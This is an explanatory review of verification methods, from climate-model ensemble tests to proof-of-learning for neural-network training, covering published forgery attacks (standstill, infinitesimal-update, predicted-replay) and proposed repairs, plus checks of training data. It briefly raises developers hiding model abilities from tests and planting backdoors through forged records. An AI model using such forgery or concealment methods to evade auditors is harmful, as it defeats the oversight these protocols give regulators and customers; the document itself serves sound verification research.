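By 2025 the atmosphere model had grown from 108 usable output variables to 275, and its developers worried that the old settings no longer suited it. Price-Broncucia and colleagues found that it now takes 130 components to capture 95% of the variation. With that many components, the old limit of two standard deviations would give a false-positive rate of about 4%, so they widened the limit to 2.24. They also enlarged the ensemble to 1,800 runs of seven steps each, because a small ensemble underestimates the spread of the minor components and makes correct runs look like outliers too often.

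They also adapted the test to another atmosphere model, MPAS-A, for which 200 twelve-step runs and 26 components are enough. One experiment shows how the test can distinguish correct code from faulty code when a tolerance cannot. They rewrote a few lines of code in two ways, one correct and one with a common counting mistake. After six simulated hours, the typical difference in horizontal wind from the original code was 0.1243 for the correct version and 0.1244 for the faulty one. The correct version failed the ensemble test in 0.22% of trials and the faulty one in 100%. The likely reason is that rounding differences vary in direction from run to run, while a mistake shifts every run in the same direction.

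The method cannot yet handle a switch from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit number is too coarse to record a temperature change of 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, so all the test runs would be identical.

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to models rewritten in another language. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* describes a translation of the atmosphere model NICAM from Fortran to C++. The final check compares ten-day runs of the new code with the spread of an ensemble from the old. It omits the principal components and the rule for passing, so it has no known false-positive rate. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* presents a new version of CESM's land model that runs on graphics processors. It compares 32 variables every six hours over five simulated years, and measures the discrepancies against the differences between ten slightly perturbed runs of the original. A run this long could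 reveal slow errors that a test of a few hours would miss.

### What a pass means

A pass means that three new runs were statistically indistinguishable from the old output on the chosen variables. The two versions may still differ, and both may be wrong. If the accepted version contains a bug, a new version that reproduces it will pass, and one that fixes it may fail. When Price-Broncucia and colleagues ran MPAS-A on a new NCAR machine, it failed 88% of trials with fused multiply-add and 0.1% without it, even though the instruction rounds less often and should in theory make the results more accurate.

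Testing whether the output is correct is harder because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) calls this the "oracle" problem. Developers can still test for some properties of correct code. For example, the developers of the ocean model MOM6 rotate the simulated region by quarter turns and check that the results stay the same. Scientists separately test whether the model represents the real climate, mainly by simulating past periods and comparing the results with observations.

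Scientists also can't use the test to judge improvements to the science. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) notes that many modifications, such as adding a physical process, are supposed to change the results. After such a change, NCAR makes a new ensemble, typically several times a year, and scientists have to decide whether the new climate is acceptable.

A pass also doesn't show that a group ran a particular published simulation as described. If the group publishes a projection for the next century, three short runs can show that the model works properly on its machine, but not which settings or emissions the group used, or whether the published files came from the model at all. The test also relies on the user's honesty. Someone who submitted copies of three runs from the reference ensemble would almost always pass without running anything on the new machine.

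To check the published simulation itself, a verifier would need its restart files, which are a climate model's checkpoints. With the same code, machine and number of processors, the verifier could replay a month and expect identical output. On a different machine, the replay would soon diverge from the original. The verifier could then run an ensemble from the restart file and check whether the recorded state at the end of the month falls within the ensemble's spread, but this test would also accept many states that the original run never reached.

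## Proof-of-learning: replaying selected steps of a training run

Two early proposals for checking neural-network training also use replay from saved states. Berghoff published the first in May 2020. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues described the second, tried it on image-recognition networks, and argued that forging a training record takes at least as much work as training.

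### Berghoff's hash tree

Berghoff was worried about attackers who plant malicious examples in the training data. Testing the finished network is unlikely to reveal the effect, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. In the basic version of his scheme, the verifier repeats the entire run from the record in the signed hash tree. That may require too much computation, so a second version adds checkpoints and spot-checks. For each chosen segment, the verifier compares the training examples with their recorded hashes and checks that the replay ends at exactly the recorded weights.

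Berghoff estimated the storage needed for checkpoints of a network with about 134 million weights. Each checkpoint takes up half a gigabyte for the weights and at most another half for the hashes over them. An optimizer that stores running averages doubles this total, so a thousand checkpoints could take up two terabytes.

He reported no experiments, and his design assumes that the same record always produces the same weights. This is often untrue on graphics processors, and an honest trainer would then fail the check. Jia and colleagues measured how large the differences become and built a tolerance for them into their protocol.

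### Ownership and outsourced training

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind for proof-of-learning. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, a court or other arbitrator could ask both sides for a record of the training. And if a model's owner spreads the training over other people's machines, each worker could prove that it did its share correctly.

The training record has to meet a higher standard in an ownership dispute than in Berghoff's problem. The thief already has the final weights, and Jia and colleagues assume that he also has the training data and knows the network's design and settings. He lacks the record of how the owner reached those weights, including the starting weights, the order of the batches and the checkpoints. Producing this record is good evidence of ownership only if the thief would need a lot of computation to fabricate another one that ends at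 the same weights.

A spoof is a record that passes verification but took less computation to produce than honest training. The protocol is meant to ensure that verifying a record takes no more computation than training, and that forging a record that passes takes at least as much as training.

Even a protocol that met both conditions would leave some disputes unresolved. Someone could query a model many times, train a copy on its answers, and keep a genuine record of that training. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot link such a copy to the original.

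### What the trainer records

The trainer runs its usual training program with extra logging. At every step it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales each update. Every k steps it also saves the weights. It then encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. The encryption prevents a thief from copying the log, and the timestamp prevents the thief from claiming to have published it first.

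The trainer can keep the training data private until the verifier asks for particular batches. The published hashes then prevent the trainer from making up data to fit the recorded weights.

Jia and colleagues considered storing hashes instead of the weights to save space. But a replay rarely reproduces the weights exactly, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely, so the verifier needs the recorded weights to measure how much the replayed ones differ. A hash can still serve as a commitment to the recorded weights, as in Berghoff's design.

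### Testing the starting weights

A thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps accurately, and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. The verifier therefore has to check the run's starting weights.

If training started from scratch, the initial weights of each layer should have been drawn separately at random from a standard distribution. The verifier checks each layer with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of weights below any given value and the share that the distribution predicts. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the weights came from that distribution. Jia and colleagues reject the record if the p-value for any layer is below 0.01. The trainer has to choose the distribution from a public list, so that nobody can invent one to fit stolen weights.

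The test can detect training within a few steps. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, at least one layer failed after an average of seven steps for one network and a single step for another, when both were still barely more accurate than random guessing. But the test can also reject networks that were initialized honestly. If a network has 20 independently drawn layers and each has a 1% chance of failing, about 18% of honest networks will fail. Jia and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for layers that are not independent, but independent layers also need a stricter threshold.

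The test also doesn't check how the weights are arranged within a layer. A forger could draw random numbers from the right distribution and arrange them in the same rank order as the stolen weights, and the layer would pass as easily as a genuine one.

According to Jia and colleagues, most models start from the weights of an earlier model rather than from random weights. The trainer must then also supply a proof for the earlier model, and so on back to a model that started from random weights. The chances of acceptance multiply along this chain, so if each honest proof passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 90% of the time.

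### Replaying the largest updates

After replaying a segment, the verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next recorded checkpoint. This is usually the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. If the distance exceeds the tolerance, δ, the verifier rejects the whole record.

To choose which segments to replay, the verifier first computes how far the weights moved in each one, which requires reading the checkpoints but no training. Within each epoch (one full pass through the training data), it then replays the Q segments with the largest movement. It picks the largest because honest updates tend to be small, whereas a forger who has to get from a random start to somebody else's weights will probably need a big jump.

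Jia and colleagues tested this rule on a spoof that joins two genuine training logs. The forger briefly trains a new network from a random start, then trains the stolen model for one more epoch, logging both runs. The combined log contains thousands of valid steps and one false one, where the weights jump from the new network to the stolen model.

In the experiments, the jump was far larger than any update from genuine training, so a verifier who replays only the largest update in each of the 200 epochs would find it. Replaying 200 steps chosen at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it, because each epoch has 390 steps.

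The disadvantage is that the forger can predict which segments the verifier will replay. Jia and colleagues note that someone who knows Q could train with a very high learning rate for a few steps in every epoch. The verifier would replay these valid but enormous steps and miss the false jump. They suggest a larger Q, some additional random checks, or regular tests of the model's accuracy, since the enormous steps would probably reduce it. Random checks are unpredictable, but they are poor at finding a single false segment.

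### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that arise when a verifier replays honest work. It also has to be smaller than the distance between two unrelated models, which Jia and colleagues call the reference distance, d_ref. They measure it by training two networks of the same design on the same data, with different random starting weights and different batches. The condition is

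largest replay error < δ < d_ref

The replay error must be far below d_ref to leave room for a useful tolerance. Each result is therefore the largest replay error divided by d_ref. A value near 1 means the replay ended about as far from the recorded weights as an independently trained model would.

The lower limit on the tolerance matters because one failed replay is enough to reject the whole record. If the tolerance is so tight that an honest segment passes 99.9% of the time, and each replay passes or fails independently, an honest record with 200 replayed segments has only an 82% chance of passing.

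The upper limit is very loose, since any tolerance below d_ref satisfies it, even one that accepts weights almost as different as those of an unrelated model. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the method, sets δ at about a hundredth of d_ref.

The original paper also suggests using the average size of a few updates as the tolerance, which seems too generous when the trainer saves every step. A forger could record the same weights before and after a step. Replaying that step would change the weights by one update, so the forged step would pass whenever the update was smaller than average. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include many of the same researchers, show in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgers can exploit a loose tolerance.

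### How closely a replay matches

Jia and colleagues measured replay errors on two ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network. They trained the smaller, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each network trained on 50,000 images for 200 epochs in batches of 128, or 78,000 steps. The replays used the same starting weights, batches and settings as the original runs.

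The table gives the largest ℓ2 errors as a share of the reference distance. The ResNet-50 figures come from the version of *Proof-of-Learning* published online in March 2021.

| What was replayed | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |
| Single steps, each from its recorded start | 0.001 | 0.002 |

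When Jia and colleagues repeated the whole ResNet-20 run, the final weights were almost as far from the original as those of an unrelated model. Comparing final weights after a full rerun would therefore be useless as a check here. Replays of single steps matched the original closely because each began from the recorded weights, so errors did not build up from one step to the next.

PyTorch, the software used for training, has an option for deterministic operations, which avoids algorithms whose results vary from run to run. Using this option reduced the error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

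Fang, Jia and colleagues (*Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, 2022) explain that the original runs and the replays used different machines, and that they could get much smaller errors only by using the same machine for both. Jia and colleagues hoped that a different kind of random number generator might remove most of the remaining noise. Such a generator would make the random numbers repeatable, but two machines could still add the same numbers in a different order. Later systems addressed this problem directly.

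The error grows with the number of steps between checkpoints. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error was still well below that of a full rerun, and for ResNet-20 it was also lower than with deterministic operations. In a test with 12 steps between checkpoints, the learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1, which is high enough to make training unstable.

### Storage against replay time

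If training has E epochs of S steps each and the trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, it saves E × S / k checkpoints. A verifier that replays Q of the intervals between checkpoints in each epoch reruns E × Q × k steps, or a fraction Q × k / S of the training. For a fixed Q, saving checkpoints less often therefore reduces the trainer's storage but increases the verifier's work by the same factor.

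ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up roughly 1.1 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. The formulas give the following figures for the 200-epoch run with Q = 1.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2.6% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that many trainers already save the weights once per epoch, and that this is often enough to keep the replay error low. But each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier who replays the largest segment in every epoch repeats the entire run. To cut the verifier's work by nine tenths, the trainer has to keep ten times as many checkpoints.

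Saving the weights as 16-bit numbers halves the storage and adds little error. The formulas count only the weights, not an optimizer's running averages.

The verifier also sees more of the training data than the small share of replayed steps suggests. Every epoch uses the same images in a new order, so the replayed batches gradually cover most of the set. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the data that the trainer must disclose as

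1 − (1 − Q × k / S)ᴱ

With ten steps between checkpoints, the verifier replays 2.6% of the training but sees over 99% of the images. Even with a checkpoint at every step, it sees 40% of them. So the hashes keep the data secret until someone asks for a check, but offer little protection during the check.

Fang and colleagues add that the verifier has to set k, because a trainer who chose a large k could expect a looser tolerance. This is a problem in an ownership dispute, which may arise years after training. The encryption causes a similar problem, since the trainer needs the verifier's public key when it publishes the log. A standard or a public authority would have to set k and the key in advance. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could prescribe δ and Q.

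### The argument that forging is expensive

Jia and colleagues claim that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training the model. They support this with two theorems, several experiments and a conjecture.

The first theorem concerns a thief who tries to recreate the owner's exact log. It describes a training step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ) + zₜ

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient, η for the learning rate and z for the noise from hardware and software. Jia and colleagues assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step and always follows the same distribution. They then prove that the entropy of the run grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy measures uncertainty, and each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely outcomes, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially. After thousands of steps, the thief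 has practically no chance of hitting the same route by repeating the training. The large errors in full reruns fit this conclusion, although Fang and colleagues later called the assumption about the noise oversimplified.

But a thief doesn't need the owner's route; any route that passes will do. One way to look for one is to work backwards from the stolen weights. To undo a step, the forger must find earlier weights x that satisfy

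x − η g(x) = θₜ

He cannot solve this directly, because the gradient depends on the unknown x. He can use a numerical method instead, trying a value for x, checking it and improving it. Each check requires a gradient, which takes about as much computation as a training step. Undoing as many steps as the owner took therefore takes at least as much computation as the original training.

This reasoning holds for a forger who solves the equation numerically at every step, but not for one who makes the log another way. Jia and colleagues could not prove even the narrower claim that inverting a whole run by such numerical methods always takes at least as much computation as training, and they present it as a conjecture.

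Their second theorem shows that the backward process has at least as much entropy as training, and more if several earlier states can lead to the same weights, which they suspect is common. This would make the original route harder to recover, but it would also give the thief more routes to choose from. The theorem therefore does little to show that spoofing requires a lot of computation.

The experiments tested whether the forger could save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. On LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, learning rates above 0.0001 made the errors grow quickly after a few steps. Working backwards also took at least about ten times as many gradient calculations as training.

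Jia and colleagues went back 50 steps on the two ResNets and replayed the resulting log. The errors were 0.048 and 0.016 of the reference distance, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject both forgeries, the second narrowly. The weights at the start of the forged logs also failed the test for randomness. The methods they tried did not work, but a better method might.

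A forger could also train forwards while steering towards the stolen weights, by adding to the training objective a penalty that grows with the distance from them. The verifier would notice, because replaying the steps would require the penalty and the stolen weights, and it accepts only known training methods. Jia and colleagues considered whether the forger could instead hide the steering in altered training data. They argue that ordinary gradient methods cannot find such data, because changing the data has no effect on the penalty. Gradient-free searches took far more calculations than training. This is evidence against one way of constructing deceptive data, but it does not rule out others.

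The claim also depends on the assumption that a forger must build the log either forwards or backwards. The theorems don't rule out inventing all the checkpoints at once and then looking for data that make the replays pass.

In a 2022 paper on the method's weaknesses, Fang and colleagues write that the original work gave no formal analysis of security, and they set out the assumptions such an analysis would need. Honest steps must be repeatable within a small, known error. Some subset of the steps, smaller than the full log, must be certain to contain an invalid step whenever the log does. Someone who has the final weights and the data must not be able to make a valid log with less computation than training takes. Fang and colleagues found that proving this last assumption would require solving open problems in learning theory, and they produced spoofs that passed the original checks with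 a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed.

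## How proof-of-learning was defeated, and the repairs proposed

The first published attack appeared in August 2021, five months after *Proof-of-Learning* went online. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) forged training records for the same two ResNets that Jia and colleagues had used. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Zhang and colleagues altered images in a similar way to control how training on them would change a network's weights. The protocol's assumptions allowed this, because under them the thief has the training data and can modify it.

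### Forging within the tolerance

Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of attack. In the jump attack, the forger trains a new network briefly, then uses altered images to try to reach the stolen weights in one last step. This did not work. A forged CIFAR-10 record that took about as long to make as an honest one had a replay error of 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.03 for the honest record.

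The standstill attack worked because the verifier checks only how far a replay ends from the next checkpoint. In the forged record, neighbouring checkpoints are closer together than the tolerance, and training on the altered images hardly changes the weights. A replay therefore ends near where it began, close enough to the next checkpoint to pass, although no training led from one checkpoint to the other. To pass the test of the starting weights, Zhang and colleagues arranged random numbers in the same rank order as the stolen weights.

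A forged step takes more computation than an honest one, so a forgery takes less computation than real training only if it has far fewer steps. It also needs enough steps to keep neighbouring checkpoints close together. On CIFAR-10, where honest training took 78,000 steps, forgeries of 1,000 to 4,000 steps met both conditions. On CIFAR-100, the original attack met them with 1,300 to 1,700 steps, and a faster version did so with 1,500 to 4,000. Within these ranges, the forgeries had smaller replay errors than the honest records, so any tolerance that accepted the honest record would also have accepted the forgery.

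### The dispute over the settings

Fang and colleagues agreed that the protocol was insecure but thought that Zhang and colleagues had tested a weakened version of it. Like Zhang and colleagues, they could not get the jump attack to work. They write that Zhang and colleagues never evaluated the attack, but Zhang and colleagues' paper does report the failed test. Fang and colleagues suggest that the attack fails because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, too few to control the 270,000 weights in ResNet-20. This can't be the whole explanation, because a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 numbers.

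Fang and colleagues' stronger objection to the standstill attack is that the verifier should choose the interval between checkpoints and can choose a short one. Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and for CIFAR-100 the tolerance was a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues made both the interval and the tolerance ten times smaller, the attack failed on CIFAR-100.

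But an interval of 100 steps was already shorter than the 390 steps that Jia and colleagues had thought often short enough, and shorter intervals take more storage. Fang and colleagues also report that, in one comparison, the standstill attack passed on both networks with a tolerance of 0.008, so a tight tolerance may not be enough to stop it.

The teams also disagree about how much computation a forgery takes. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a forged step takes as much as 31 ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues timed the released code, and their formula implies more than 140, in which case any forgery longer than about 540 steps would take more computation than training. That figure is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' measurements, in which forgeries of up to 4,000 steps took less time than the honest run.

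### A forgery that passes when every update is checked

Fang and colleagues then exploited the fixed tolerance without altering any images. In their infinitesimal update attack, the recorded settings keep every update close to zero. The verifier compares the recorded change in the weights with the change its replay produces. If both changes are far smaller than the tolerance, so is the difference between them, whatever their directions.

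The tolerance applies to each segment separately, so the accepted differences can add up to the whole distance between two unrelated models. In these tests the tolerance was 0.8% of the reference distance. A record with 7,800 equal segments could cover the reference distance in steps of about 0.013%, a sixtieth of the tolerance. The verifier can't tighten the tolerance enough to reject such steps without also rejecting honest records, because honest replays of single steps differ from the record by 0.1% to 0.2%.

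In the experiments, the verifier replayed every update, which takes as much computation as the training the record describes. The forgeries still passed on both networks, though making them required no training. Fang and colleagues estimate that forging each segment takes at most as much computation as one forward pass, in which the network processes its input without changing any weights. An honest training step takes about as much as three forward passes, so an honest segment of ten steps takes about as much as thirty.

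### Predicting which updates the verifier replays

Jia and colleagues had warned about the other attack that Fang and colleagues used. A forger who knows Q, the number of updates the verifier replays per epoch, includes a few valid but enormous updates so that the verifier checks those instead of the invented ones. When Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5, the verifier always selected the five valid updates and missed the invented ones.

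Checking fewer updates therefore also reduces the computation needed to forge a proof, since the forger has to compute only the updates that the verifier will replay. With a checkpoint at every step and Q = 5, this is five steps out of 390, or 1.3% of the training. The forger must know Q, because a verifier who replayed one more update per epoch than the forger expected would find a false one.

### What a security proof would need

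Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet prove a protocol of this kind secure. One obstacle is the noise in training. They prove that each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest replays, say 99%. If forged updates follow a known probability distribution, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the first tolerance is larger than the second, no tolerance can meet both requirements.

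These theorems show that a best tolerance exists but give no method for finding it. To calculate it, the verifier would need to know how the noise behaves at each set of weights on the trainer's hardware and software. The assumption about forged updates is also doubtful, because a forger who knows the tolerance can choose updates that fall within it.

The other obstacle would remain even if replays were exact. A forger might use less computation than honest training to find a history of valid steps that ends at the stolen weights. Replaying it would reveal nothing wrong. Whether knowing the final weights reduces the computation needed to find such a history is an open problem.

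Training another network in the ordinary way will not reproduce the stolen weights. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with different random choices, the final weights were on average 71 apart in ℓ2 distance, while their norm was only 55. The forger therefore has to use the stolen weights as a guide.

Fang and colleagues tried several ways to move a forger's network towards the weights of a stolen model through training. They measured how a training step on each single image would move the network. No image brought it closer to the stolen model, either at the start or after 200 epochs, so reordering the data is unlikely to help. They also tried creating artificial data to pull the network towards the stolen weights, but reducing the distance often increased the training error. Finally, they let the forger use a specially designed update rule, which the protocol would not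 allow. The distance then fell steadily but was still large after as much computation as honest training requires.

Fang and colleagues believe that no method currently exists for making valid histories with little computation, but acknowledge that their experiments can't exclude one. The single-image test, for example, rules out direct progress towards the stolen weights but not a route that first leads away from them. They also prove that a method using much less computation than training would tend to produce histories that honest training rarely produces, provided that the amount of computation in honest runs does not vary much. A verifier could in principle look for such histories, but would first need to know which ones are rare.

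### Random checks and relative tolerances

The predictable choice of updates is the easier weakness to repair, because the verifier can draw segments at random after the trainer has committed to the record. In the attack with Q = 5, almost 99% of the updates are false, so two random draws would very probably include at least one false update. The verifier should also replay the largest updates to catch a single false jump between two genuine logs.

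Neither choice helps against the infinitesimal update attack, because its false segments pass however many of them the verifier replays.

For this weakness, Fang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed tolerance with one that depends on the size of the update. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ the change in the replay, the verifier accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

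where the bars denote length and α is a constant. With α = 1, the two changes must point in directions less than 60 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a tiny invented update fails as surely as a large one.

With this rule, the verifier rejected both the standstill attack and the infinitesimal update attack. It accepted an honest run with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than usual in all five trials, so small updates alone did not cause a rejection. The rule assumes that noise is small compared with each update, which may not hold when training has almost stopped or when the two machines differ a lot. The 60-degree limit also allows a forger to turn each step partly towards the stolen weights. Fang and colleagues leave open whether someone could design an attack that evades the rule.

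Zhang and colleagues also considered making the tolerance looser early in training and tighter later, when honest replay errors are smaller. They pointed out that a forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, accept that some false records will pass and try to make forgery unprofitable. They designed their protocol for a blockchain where trainers earn a reward for completing training tasks. The trainer divides the run into stages and posts a hash of the weights after each one. After the hashes are posted, the verifier secretly picks a few stages and replays them.

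The protocol also fixes the random seed and removes the tolerance, so the replayed weights must equal the recorded ones exactly. The seed depends on the trainer's identity and the latest block of the blockchain, so a trainer can't submit someone else's record or a model trained in advance.

Suppose that honest training costs M and that the trainer receives a reward R if the record passes. If caught, the trainer pays a penalty of γR. A trainer who does a share ρ of the work and passes with probability π can expect a profit of

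π × R − (1 − π) × γR − ρM

if no other trainers are competing for the task. Take a reward of twice the training cost, no penalty, and ten random checks on 1,000 stages. Honest training earns a profit of M. Skipping 10% of the stages leads to an expected loss of about 0.2M, because the record passes only 35% of the time. Skipping a single stage saves 0.001M but reduces the expected reward by 0.02M.

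Zhao and colleagues prove that a few checks are enough in general. With no penalty, the number of checks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of stages. In the example, their bound is 16 checks, or 1.6% of the training. With a penalty comparable to the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough regardless of the number of stages.

These results assume that the trainer cares only about the payments. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor in the model might willingly give up 0.02M to do it. With ten checks on 1,000 stages, one false stage escapes detection 99% of the time.

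Payments also affect the verifiers. If cheating is never profitable, rational trainers won't cheat, so a verifier can save work by approving every record without checking it. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail" and checking costs anything, no system of rewards can give both sides a stable reason to be honest. Their solution resembles the ringers in volunteer computing. The trainer secretly runs some stages with one of two alternative seeds, and verifiers earn a reward for identifying those stages and the seed used in each. Guessing leads to penalties. Several verifiers check the same stages, and the system compares their reports. It is designed to work with five verifiers even if two collude.

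The exact comparison is a weaker point because a fixed seed does not remove the hardware and software errors that Jia and colleagues measured in replays. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different machines may round differently, and suggest high-precision arithmetic with a very small tolerance. They trained small networks on a single computer, so their experiments don't show whether honest records would pass on someone else's machine.

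### Judging a record by the data it implies

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, propose a method for settling ownership disputes that does not compare replays within a tolerance. The verifier receives the checkpoints and the training program, but not the original training data. It creates a small set of artificial images that would move the weights from one checkpoint to the next in roughly the recorded way. It then trains three new networks on these images and measures their accuracy on real test data. If several people claim the model, the verifier accepts the record whose artificial images give the highest accuracy.

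An honest record should contain a lot of information about the training data. If a forger steers the weights towards a stolen model or invents the checkpoints, the record should contain less of this information and the artificial images should be less useful. Chang and colleagues support this with a theorem about the statistical dependence between data and checkpoints. Their claim that stronger dependence produces better artificial images rests on an analogy with sending a message through a noisy channel.

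The theorem depends on two assumptions about computation. The first is that any training method that doesn't use the stolen model as a guide needs at least as much computation as honest training to reach that model. The second is that finding data to produce a given update takes more computation than computing an update, unless the program ignores its data. The second assumption rules out an important way of making valid histories with little computation, but Fang and colleagues left open whether such histories exist.

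Chang and colleagues tested the method on seven forged records, including one made with the infinitesimal update attack. The table gives the accuracy for the honest record divided by the accuracy for the most successful forgery. The verifier picks the honest record only if the ratio is above 1.

| Network and data | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
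| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the largest set of artificial images, the verifier always chose correctly, but on CIFAR-10 the lead over the best forgery was only 7% to 19%. With 100 images or fewer on CIFAR-10, a forger won every time. Chang and colleagues expect the method to work better for larger networks and harder data. The CIFAR-100 results fit this expectation, but on CIFAR-10 the simplest network had the clearest margin.

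The most successful forgeries usually came from a training program that secretly pulled the weights towards the stolen model. Jia and colleagues had ruled out such programs by accepting only known training methods. Chang and colleagues assume that the verifier receives an executable program and cannot tell what it does internally.

The verifier needs test data similar to the training data, and an honest record to compare with the forged ones. If the only claimant is a forger, the method accepts the forged record, so it can't establish whether a lone claimant carried out the training run.

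Chang and colleagues also tested an older scheme that looks for suspicious statistics in the checkpoints. Five of the six properties it checks were the same for an honest record and a forged one. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller in an honest record, but it was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forged one.

### Chained watermarks

In *PoLO*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replace replay with watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a network's weights that someone who knows what to look for can detect. They argue that exact matching, as in Zhao and colleagues' protocol, will reject honest work because recomputed weights rarely agree exactly. A watermark can still be detected after small changes to the weights.

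The trainer divides the run into stretches and embeds a watermark in the weights during each one. The watermark's pattern depends on a hash of the weights at the end of the previous stretch, so the trainer cannot know it before those weights exist. To check a stretch, the verifier computes the expected pattern from the earlier checkpoint and looks for it in the later one. The watermark in the finished model also serves as evidence of ownership. The verifier needs no training data and repeats no training, so verification takes 1.5% to 10% as much work as in earlier methods, according to Deng and colleagues.

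This scheme has no replay tolerance for the infinitesimal update attack to exploit. But it adds the assumption that nobody can embed the right patterns without doing roughly as much work as training. Finding a pattern shows that someone embedded it after the previous checkpoint existed. Unlike a replay, it doesn't test whether the rest of the change in the weights came from the stated data and settings.

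Deng and colleagues report that forging a record took 1.1 to 4 times as much computation as making an honest one. At the lower end, a forger who cut the work by a tenth would need no more computation than an honest record takes. The figures come from two attacks that they devised themselves. Jia and colleagues had relied on the same kind of evidence.

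## Checking which data a model was trained on

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who trained a model. A regulator or customer more often wants to know how it was trained, such as whether the data included texts on breaking into computers, whether the developer did the safety training it advertises, or how much computation the run used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tries to answer such questions from a training transcript. It defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights.

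Testing the finished model is a poor way to answer these questions, because a developer can hide some of the model's abilities from the tests. An auditor who knows the training data has a better idea of what to look for, but developers can falsify their own reports of it. An accurate account of the data would also show roughly how much computation training took.

Checking which data a model was trained on is harder than proving who owns it. A thief gains nothing by forging a training record if the forgery takes more computation than honest training, but a developer hiding a forbidden dataset might be willing to use ten times as much. The protocol therefore has to withstand every feasible forgery. Choi and colleagues cannot prove that their protocol can. They offer a set of tests, which they tried against known attacks, and they assume that the trainer will give its data, code and weights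 to a verifier who keeps them secret.

### A random seed that depends on the data

A forger who alters training data to steer the weights, as Zhang and colleagues did, has to know the weights at the step where the altered data come up. Choi and colleagues take that knowledge away by computing the run's random seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function, and ∘ joins values end to end. The trainer picks r, a 32-bit number, so it can repeat the run with different random choices. Public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

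Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the position of every document. A forger who alters a batch to suit certain weights therefore gets a run that will almost certainly never reach those weights. The attack would still work with data that pushed the weights in the desired direction whatever their values, but nobody knows how to make such data. The rule also stops a forger from giving the starting weights the same rank order as the finished ones, as Zhang and colleagues did.

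A forger could still try all four billion values of r to look for one that leads to the right final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would fail. Swapping neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer with 1,000 neurons thus has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them. If the arrangements lie far apart, a new start has practically no chance of ending near a particular one. The argument fails for linear models, where every start leads to nearly the same weights, and Choi and colleagues leave open which assumption would make it hold for other networks.

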